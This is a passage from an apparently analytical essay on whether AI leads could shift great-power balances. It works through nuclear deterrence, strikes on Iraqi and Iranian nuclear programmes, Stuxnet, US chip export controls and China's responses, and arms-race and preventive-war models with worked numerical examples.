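Military superiority would therefore let a state dictate to another nuclear power on matters of survival only if it overturned nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls such superiority a "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state overpower others without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

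A state also has to turn a technological lead into usable power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives before it gave a state more wealth or influence. Winter-Levy points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology and still lost. Equally capable rivals are further from a decisive advantage, since one of them must build a large lead and turn it into weapons before the other catches up. Pimpale thinks one side is less likely to manage this if AI takes months or years to become superintelligent, because several projects could then advance together.

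### Limited attacks between states that can destroy each other

If neither side can disarm the other, all-out war becomes very unlikely, but smaller attacks may become more tempting. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. An attacker may reason that its rival will not risk destruction over a damaged factory or a border post. This reasoning becomes more convincing as both arsenals become more secure.

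In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. India fought to drive them out but kept its troops on its side of the line. Both the attack and India's restraint fit the paradox. But the two countries had also fought over Kashmir before either tested a nuclear weapon, so the case does not prove that nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan to attack.

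Goldstein and Salib expect AGI to strengthen this pattern. America's nuclear arsenal did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's survival and a nuclear threat would not have been believable. A country with much better AI could win more such wars and might therefore start more of them, while still avoiding any invasion of another nuclear power. Between equals, however, the paradox leaves both sides equally free to attack, so an attacker should expect a reply in kind, whether a cyberattack or an economic measure such as China's controls on rare-earth exports.

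Limited pressure, such as sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks, also has a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Winter-Levy observes that the United States has little leverage on issues that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation.

The attacker cannot be sure where the nuclear threshold lies. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a strategy of making many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, and finds that its weakness is that it is hard to predict which demand will start one. A leader might endure heavy losses and then react violently to a minor insult. If each act of sabotage had a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, ten acts would carry a combined risk of almost 10 per cent, and an attacker that has to keep setting back an equal may need more than ten. Some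 targets carry a much higher risk than others. A state that breaks into a rival's military network only to spy or cause delays may find that the same network controls nuclear weapons, and the rival may mistake the intrusion for the start of a disarming strike.

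## How long a setback lasts: nuclear programmes and AI chips

An attack that provokes no retaliation may still gain the attacker little, because the rival can repair the damage. The rival can also protect its project against the next attack by spreading it over several sites, burying it or hiding it. It can replace what it lost with something easier to get and put more money and people into the work.

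### Calculating the net delay

Suppose a project has *T* months of work left. An attack adds *S* months of work, and the rival then works *g* times as fast as it would have without the attack. It finishes (T + S)/g months after the attack instead of *T* months after it, so

net delay = (T + S)/g − T

The table applies this to a project with 24 months left, after an attack that adds 12 months of work.

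| Speed after the attack (*g*) | Months until completion | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 36 | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 30 | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 24 | None |
| 2.0 | 18 | Finishes 6 months early |

The rival makes up all the lost time if *g* is at least 1 + S/T. If the project is ten years from completion, working 10 per cent faster is enough to make up 12 months of lost work. If it is six months from completion, the rival would have to work three times as fast. But an advanced programme may lose less work, because its staff already know how to rebuild. If it loses three months of work instead of 12, it needs to work only 1.5 times as fast.

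The attacker can strike again. If the rival in the table works 1.5 times as fast and suffers a second attack of the same size after a year, it finishes eight months late instead of on time. But by the second attack, the rival will have had a year to bury and disperse likely targets.

The formula assumes that the rival wants to finish the project whether or not anyone attacks it. But an attack may persuade the rival to give up, or to start serious work on a project it had only been considering.

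### How Iraq responded to the bombing of Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Iraq never built a nuclear weapon, and supporters of preventive strikes have often cited the raid as a success. But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. It also finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium in a reactor. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

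Osirak was also less dangerous than it seemed. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer explains that Iraq intended to use the reactor to gain experience, not to produce plutonium for weapons. That experience would be useful if Iraq later acquired a more suitable reactor outside international inspection. Had Iraq tried to make plutonium at Osirak illegally, it would probably have lost its fuel supply.

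In the formula, the raid increased *S* by closing off the plutonium route, but it also greatly increased *g*. The net effect depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. He might have started a weapons programme anyway, since Iraq had been at war with Iran since 1980, and in that case forcing him onto the slower route was a gain for Israel. The Iraqi sources can show that the programme began in response to the raid, but not that it would never have begun otherwise.

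Iraq's programme ended because of the 1991 Gulf War and the United Nations inspectors who dismantled it afterwards. The inspectors could search buildings, read documents and question scientists, none of which Israel could do from the air. Iraq accepted them because it had lost a war, and an equally capable rival is unlikely to accept such inspections.

### Attacks on other nuclear programmes

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, including the one on Osirak. It finds that peacetime attacks delayed the target country's nuclear programme only modestly. Wartime attacks caused shorter delays, because the attackers often missed their targets or did not know where the important ones were.

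The peacetime result rests on very few cases. A later article, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), counted two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Both countries had concentrated their facilities in one place and relied on foreign help. After the Osirak raid, France refused to go on assisting Iraq's nuclear programme, which added a political effect to the physical damage.

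Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that Iran would be a harder target because it had spread its programme over many sites and had enough skilled people to rebuild them fairly quickly without much outside help. Iran had also kept an enrichment plant near the city of Qom secret until 2009, so it might have other plants that an attacker wouldn't know about.

Successful strikes came well before the target was close to a bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that an attack at that stage is hardest to justify under international law and most likely to bring condemnation. The net-delay formula also suggests that an early strike is easier to offset, because a target with many years of work left can catch up with only a small increase in effort. An early strike therefore works best when the target depends on suppliers that will not return, because extra effort cannot easily replace them.

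Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effects of a strike depend on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear technology may decide that rebuilding is not worth it. A state that can already produce its own nuclear material has experts and officials who favour continuing, and its past investments give it another reason to do so. An attack may make such a state speed up its programme. She offers this only as a plausible hypothesis, because the long-term outcome also depends on the target's security environment. If the hypothesis is right, a rival at parity with its attacker is likely to respond by speeding up.

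### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that sabotaged the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, and the worm altered their speed so that they broke. According to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, Stuxnet put nearly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges out of use.

That is about 11 per cent of the machines. If all 9,000 had been running equally well and Iran had taken a full year to replace the broken ones, it would have lost about 40 days of production. This rough estimate leaves out the time engineers spent looking for the fault, which could have been longer than 40 days, and any spare machines Iran had ready, which would have reduced the loss.

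Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to figures from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. Cato quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks the Stuxnet worm at best slowed enrichment temporarily. The tenfold growth shows that the worm did not stop the programme, but it does not rule out an effect, because the stock might have grown even faster without the worm.

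Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, is more sceptical. She calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, judges that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed, and argues that it may even have benefited Iran overall. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* notes that she found many claims of crippling damage but little verifiable evidence.

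A cyberattack like Stuxnet is also difficult to repeat. Once engineers know how the worm entered and what it did, they can close that route and check their other equipment. By contrast, a bomber that destroys one building can destroy another in the same way, unless the target has moved underground.

### Bombing Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be working. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had lost the use of nearly 22,000 centrifuges, as Iran International reported in *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

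President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme, but an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, put the setback at only "a few months", according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back 'a few months'* (2025). American agencies later put it at about six months. They had estimated before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards raised that to nine to twelve, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

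The delay was short partly because Iran had already done most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but going from 60 to 90 takes far less work than reaching 60. By the agency's measure, the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Even an attack that destroyed nine-tenths of it would have left roughly enough for one bomb.

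The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the two sides agreed a truce on 7 April. In early May the estimate was still nine to twelve months, according to the Miami Herald's sources. American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, Iran's leadership and its arms industry. Israel did hit nuclear targets, but few remained, and some of those were probably too deep for American bombs to reach. Iran responded to the war by choking off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about 20 per cent of the world's oil supplies.

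The estimate is of how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to, so an unchanged estimate after ten months does not mean that Iran had spent those months trying and failing to build one. If Iran had begun a successful effort right after the June 2025 strikes, it could have had a weapon between March and June 2026. The strikes lengthened the time Iran would need, but they did not determine whether or when it would start.

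Intelligence estimates may also understate the damage. Attacks on air defences left Iran less able to protect its nuclear sites if it tried to build a weapon. Israel also killed leading nuclear scientists, and the former inspector David Albright argued that their deaths made an Iranian bomb less certain to work. Iran can rebuild a centrifuge hall from drawings, but it may need years to replace people who know from experience why a design fails.

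American officials described Iran's response inconsistently. In written testimony in March 2026, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said the June strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme and Iran had made no effort to rebuild it, Hall and Schneid (2026) reported in *TIME*. In her spoken testimony, she said Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage and still intended to rebuild, according to Al-Monitor (2026), a Middle East news site. Both accounts are consistent with wrecked plants, but they differ on whether Iran had begun to recover, which matters much more for how long the setback will last.

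### What inspectors lost sight of

The attacks made Iran's remaining nuclear material much harder to monitor. Before June 2025, inspectors had verified all but eight of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could not establish the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, or whether enrichment had stopped. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material. The agency also had no current count of centrifuges, but that problem dated from February 2021, when it lost access to the workshops that made them.

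Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began and they could not go. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, and was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believed the plant was in the tunnels.

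The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iranian officials had said the country stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. Nobody outside Iran could check this claim. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that when the IAEA's board met in November 2026, its inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in Iran in the previous three months. Iran had still not accounted for its highly enriched uranium. In February, before the second war, the IAEA and Western powers had believed that most of it was intact, ThePrint reported.

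Iran also had somewhere to rebuild. The Institute for Science and International Security identified the tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a possible site for making centrifuges and enriching uranium. The Pentagon hurried to test munitions that might penetrate deeper than the bombs it used in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026). The target can dig deeper whenever the attacker builds a better bomb, and who gives up first depends partly on the relative cost of bombs and tunnels.

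More bombing did not clearly make Iran more willing to give up its uranium. In July 2026 American intelligence analysts judged that continued strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position*, 2026). In October Vice President Vance was still asking for a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war (Murphy, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, 2026). Iran's security chief repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

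By late 2026, Iran had lost its known enrichment plants but probably not its most valuable material. The absence of a known bomb is weak evidence that the strikes worked, because Iran might not have built one anyway. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA believed that its effort to develop a warhead had stopped in 2003. Iran was also far weaker than its attackers, which could bomb it repeatedly. A state that could keep enemy aircraft away from its repair crews would recover faster.

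### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Export controls on AI chips set a rival back by making it harder to get what it needs next, whereas bombing destroys what it has already built. The controls are also a better test of whether a near-equal rival can be constrained, because China is much closer to the United States in power than Iran is.

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from exporting the best of these chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. It has since changed the rules repeatedly.

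| Date | American policy | What it meant for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips | Nvidia offered the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Barred the A800 and H800 too | Nvidia offered the H20, with about 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need | Chinese chipmakers had to rely on stockpiles and domestic suppliers |
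| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Legal sales of the H20 stopped |
| August 2025 | Licensed the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider licences for the H200 case by case | Companies could buy a much better chip if both governments allowed it |

The strength of the controls on Chinese companies has changed from year to year, and at first they left large gaps. The H800 did the arithmetic used in AI training about as fast as the H100, and only its connections to other chips were slower. Nvidia introduced it in March 2023, so Chinese companies had about seven months to buy it before Washington closed the gap, and the chips remained useful long afterwards. The H20 was poor for training models but good at running them, because it had a lot of fast memory. The H200, which Washington decided to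 license in 2026, has more than six times the H20's processing speed.

The controls on equipment have been more consistent. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and it has never delivered one to China. Japan and the Netherlands also restricted sales of some less advanced machines in 2023. Without these controls, China could have replaced the missing Nvidia chips more easily by making its own.

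China's shortage of AI chips was substantial. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Nvidia was selling millions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had 15 per cent. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and China had reasons to hide some of its own. The export controls were also not the only cause of the difference, since American companies had more money to spend on chips.

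### China's workarounds

Chinese companies have used most of the methods available to a state under attack. They have dispersed their computing by renting capacity in data centres abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. The controls restrict where chips go, and for most of this period they did not stop Chinese companies from using chips in Malaysia over the internet.

Other companies hid their purchases. Smugglers bought chips through shell companies and sent them to China through third countries. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to Gregory Allen of CSIS, another Washington think tank, Huawei also used intermediaries to obtain more than two million processor dies, the unpackaged cores of chips, from TSMC.

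Substitution has been slower and more expensive. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made on older machines, sooner than many in Washington had expected. In 2025 Huawei introduced an AI system that linked 384 of its own chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that it delivered about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's leading system, which had 72 chips, and used about four times the electricity. Each Huawei chip was thus about a third as powerful as each of Nvidia's. China has plenty of electricity to run such systems, but it makes few chips and cannot easily supply five times as many for each one.

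Chinese engineers also learned to do more with the chips they had. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. To cope with the slower links between the chips, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each one to manage communication. This recovered part of the performance lost to the controls, but it took computing power and engineers' time. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

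The Chinese government increased its own effort, setting up a third state investment fund for semiconductors in 2024, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which could generate the light but had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for producing them was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the restriction on ASML's machines will have held for more than a decade since the Netherlands first withheld a licence in 2019.

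The net-delay formula needs adjusting for controls, which slow a rival for as long as they last. Suppose a shortage of chips reduces a rival's speed to 60 per cent of normal, and extra effort then makes it 1.2 times as fast. The rival now works at 72 per cent of its normal speed, so a 24-month project takes about 33 months. To cancel the delay, the effort would have to make it 1.67 times as fast. Unlike repairs after a bombing, though, this effort may leave the rival with its own chip industry, and the controls will then no longer limit its supply.

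### Rare earths as a countermeasure

China could also cut off supplies the United States needs. It refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and electronics. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two other metals important for electronics, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States.

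In April 2025, after the United States imposed steep new tariffs, China required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks Ford had to pause production at a factory in Chicago. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 chip to China again that summer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to an agreement on rare-earth magnets. China got some relief from the chip controls partly because it could withhold exports that American manufacturers needed. Iran could apply similar pressure only by disrupting the oil trade.

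In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which would have covered some products made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a recent rule extending its own restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

Rare-earth controls have the same weakness as chip controls. They encourage the target to find other suppliers, and the United States and its allies have been paying for new mines and refineries. But a refinery takes years to build, while a car factory can run out of magnets in weeks. Until the alternatives are ready, each side can do the other serious harm, so each has a reason to show restraint.

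### The gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a set of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a larger lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity ability.

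Both figures compare open models with closed ones, so they only roughly measure the gap between the two countries. Chinese companies may have better models that they have not released, and the leading American companies certainly do. Chinese developers may also have narrowed the gap by training on the outputs of American models, which helps more with catching up than with overtaking.

A shortage of chips can cause a surprisingly short delay. If the leaders' largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a rival with half their computing power can match what they used six months earlier, and one with a quarter can match what they used a year earlier. At that rate, the fivefold difference that Pilz and colleagues found would put China about 14 months behind. The measured gap is much smaller. Better methods, copying and smuggled or rented chips may all have helped China narrow it, and a country's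 total computing power is also a poor measure of what its best laboratory can use.

### Whether the controls worked

Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese companies still trail American ones, and that people at the Chinese companies name chips as their main constraint. China's domestic industry has not filled the gap. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, which they probably would not have done if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful. On this view, the controls preserved a lead that would otherwise have shrunk further or disappeared.

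Critics reply that the controls gave Huawei the customers it needed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure and said in 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent. Nvidia had an interest in selling more chips, but the argument does not depend on its motives. Chinese companies that could buy the best chips from Nvidia had little reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, but they gained a strong reason when that supply became unreliable. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 suggests that the government now values independence more than extra computing power.

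China began its drive for self-sufficiency well before the controls, however. It set up its first large semiconductor fund in 2014, and a year later its *Made in China 2025* plan set ambitious targets for domestic production. Some of the recent spending would have happened without American pressure, so *g* in the formula measures only the extra speed that the pressure caused.

Nobody can observe how China would have developed with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips since 2022. A three-month gap could exist because the controls stopped China from drawing level, or because American companies' money and experience kept them ahead and the controls made no difference. Comparing the gap before and after 2022 does not settle the matter, because the rules kept changing, chips bought under one rule were still running under the next, and Chinese researchers were improving their methods throughout.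 The answer may also depend on the date, since controls that slow Chinese models in 2026 could leave Washington with less influence in the 2030s if China by then makes all the chips it needs.

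## Arms races and the temptation to strike before a rival catches up

A state that attacks a rival or cuts off its supplies also frightens it, which gives it more reason to arm. This is one form of the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. The steps one state takes to feel safer make other states feel less safe, so they arm in response, and the first state may end up no safer than before. This can happen even if neither side wants a war, as long as each is unsure what the other will do with its weapons.

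Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the two hard to tell apart. In the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that the same AI often serves both civilian and military purposes, so inspectors would have to pry into a state's economic and military secrets to find out what the AI was for. Rendall and colleagues add that analysts cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that two governments may disagree about which is ahead.

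Public statements in the United States have added to the pressure to race. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which gives China and Russia reason to worry. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American efforts to get there first could help push China into a race.

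### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, turned this process into a pair of equations:

dx/dt = r<sub>x</sub>y − b<sub>x</sub>x + g<sub>x</sub>

dy/dt = r<sub>y</sub>x − b<sub>y</sub>y + g<sub>y</sub>

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of arms. The reaction coefficient, *r*, measures how strongly a side responds to the other's arms, and the burden coefficient, *b*, measures how strongly the expense of its own arms discourages it from adding more. The constant *g* represents motives, such as ambition or an old grievance, that would lead a side to arm even against an unarmed rival.

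Suppose two equal rivals each have a *b* of 1 and a *g* of 10. Their arms stop growing when both reach *g*/(*b* − *r*), which is 20 if *r* is 0.5 and 100 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1, each side adds 10 units every year without end, and if *r* is higher, growth keeps accelerating. A small increase in nervousness therefore matters much more when the rivals are already nervous. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.55 lifts the final level from 20 to about 22, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the level to 200.

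Expense may be a weaker brake on AI than on ordinary weapons, because a data centre can pay for itself, while a state with thousands of tanks earns nothing from them. If commercial income cut both sides' *b* from 1 to 0.6, rivals with an *r* of 0.5 would settle at 100 instead of 20.

Richardson found that his equations closely matched the growth of arms spending before 1914. But he had only a handful of annual figures, and many other formulas would fit them too. The equations also do not account for leaders' choices. Richardson thought they described what would happen if people did not stop to think.

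### How constraining a rival can speed up the race

In Richardson's model, destroying some of a rival's arms has no lasting effect. The final level of arms depends on the model's coefficients, not on how many arms each side starts with, so the rival rebuilds to the level it would have reached anyway.

An attack does have a lasting effect if it makes the rival more hostile. Suppose it raises the rival's *g* from 10 to 15. With both sides' *r* at 0.5, the rival's arms settle at about 27 instead of 20. The attacker's arms rise to about 23 because it has to answer the build-up it provoked. With *r* at 0.9, the rival ends up with 126 and the attacker with 124, up from 100 each. If the attack also raised the rival's *r* from 0.9 to 1.2, the race would never settle.

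Cutting off supplies can reduce arming on both sides, because it makes arming more expensive for the target. Suppose an embargo raises the target's *b* from 1 to 1.5 while *r* stays at 0.9 on both sides. The target then settles at about 28 and the state imposing the embargo at about 35, both far below the 100 they would reach without it. But if the target learns to make the supplies itself, its *b* falls back to 1 while its resentment may remain. With its *g* at 15, the target settles at 126, more than without the embargo. The American chip controls could have either effect, depending on how soon China can make its own advanced chips and how much of its effort comes from resentment of the controls.

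### Why a shift in power can cause war

An arms race that never settles need not lead to war if the two sides stay level. The danger is greater when one side expects to fall behind. That side may then consider a preventive attack, which means attacking now because it expects the rival to be stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an enemy attack that seems about to happen.

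The state that expects to grow stronger would like to avoid this attack by promising to be generous. But it faces a commitment problem, because it will later gain by breaking the promise and nobody will be able to stop it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the standard analysis by the political scientist Robert Powell, shows that a large and rapid shift in power can cause war even if neither side is hiding anything about its strength or resolve.

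Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 each year, and each values next year's payoff at 0.9 times this year's. Owning the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war lowers each side's payoff by 1, and the winner keeps the prize for good. A state with an even chance of winning expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting now.

If it waits and its chance falls to 0.4, fighting next year will be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Its stronger rival will then have no reason to leave it with more than that. The rival can try to buy peace by giving up the whole of this year's prize, but it can offer no more than

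1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7

This is less than 4, so the declining state attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.45, the state can get up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 from peace, so it does better to accept. The same calculation applies to a leader whose rival is catching up.

| Chance of winning now | Chance next year | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
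| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 3.7 | War |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.6 | War |

If two equal states split the prize evenly forever, each would get 5, more than the 4 that either expects from war. But if one state's chance of winning rises to 0.6, it can cut the other's share to 0.3 a year, and the declining state can foresee this.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the chance of winning a war falls from 0.5 to 0.45 in the first year and to 0.4 in the second, the rival can make an acceptable offer each year, and war never becomes worthwhile.

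Raising the cost of war may not stop a declining state from attacking, because it makes fighting less attractive this year but also weakens the state's bargaining position next year. If war costs 3 instead of 1 and the state's chance of winning will fall to 0.4, fighting now is worth 2 and peace is worth at most 1.9, so the state still attacks. At a cost of 4, fighting is worth only 1. The rival can always match that by giving up this year's prize, so the declining state keeps the peace however far its chance of winning will fall.

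The harm from nuclear retaliation would be far greater than 4 on this scale. Preventive war between two nuclear powers therefore makes sense only if the attacker believes it can keep the fighting limited or expects to lose its own deterrent by waiting.

The historical record is mixed. In 1914 German leaders feared a Russian army programme due to finish in 1917, and some of them wanted to fight while Germany could still win. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. In the 1960s the United States considered striking China's nuclear facilities and decided not to.

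### How large a shift AI might cause

By rough measures, the best Chinese models were three to seven months behind the best American ones in late 2026. A lead of a few months matters much more when technology is moving quickly, though the same gap in military power would suggest near-parity.

Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. At ten times the usual pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lead almost six years.

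Such acceleration could come from AI systems that help build better AI systems. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think the early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

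The balance of military power is likely to shift more slowly than AI capabilities improve. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon notes that turning an idea into a usable weapon takes engineering, factories and training. Karl Mueller, another contributor, assumes that a country would need more than a few years to integrate AGI into its economy and armed forces. Such delays would break one large shift into several smaller ones, which would be safer, judging by the model. The delays offer less protection against cyberattack, because a state can use a new cyber capability without building anything.

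Two other contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long period before AGI when states don't know how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. She thinks a quick and open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage answers that kind of optimism with evidence that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety. Powell's analysis is another reason for caution, because the balance of power would shift more each year in a faster race. Kreps's argument is stronger if uncertainty is the main cause of war than if leaders attack because they correctly foresee their own decline.

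### Whether leaders would attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios in which AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They judge the probability of such a war low in absolute terms, but find that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One likely reason is that a state with AGI already knows that it works and may have better weapons because of it, whereas a state trying to stop a rival has to act on a forecast.

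Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a later version of the analysis from the research organisation RAND. This version uses four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, its costs, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first state to develop AGI will keep its lead.

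These conditions are hard to meet together, as a simple example shows. Suppose a government would lose 100 if a stronger rival came to dominate it. It sees a 50 per cent chance that the rival would try, and a 40 per cent chance that a strike would prevent this. The strike would then reduce its expected loss by 20. If the strike also carried a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war in which the government would lose 300, it would add an expected loss of 30, which is enough to rule it out. But if the government becomes certain that the rival will dominate it and that the strike will work, the strike is worth 100 and the same risk of war looks acceptable.

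Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore matter more than its actual capabilities, as Mueller also argues. Clark points out that it is natural for government advisers to tell leaders how powerful AI may become, but that leaders who are convinced of this are more likely to attack.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that leaders would attack a rival to stop it from developing superintelligence. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. China may not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work through espionage and then try to use the technology better.

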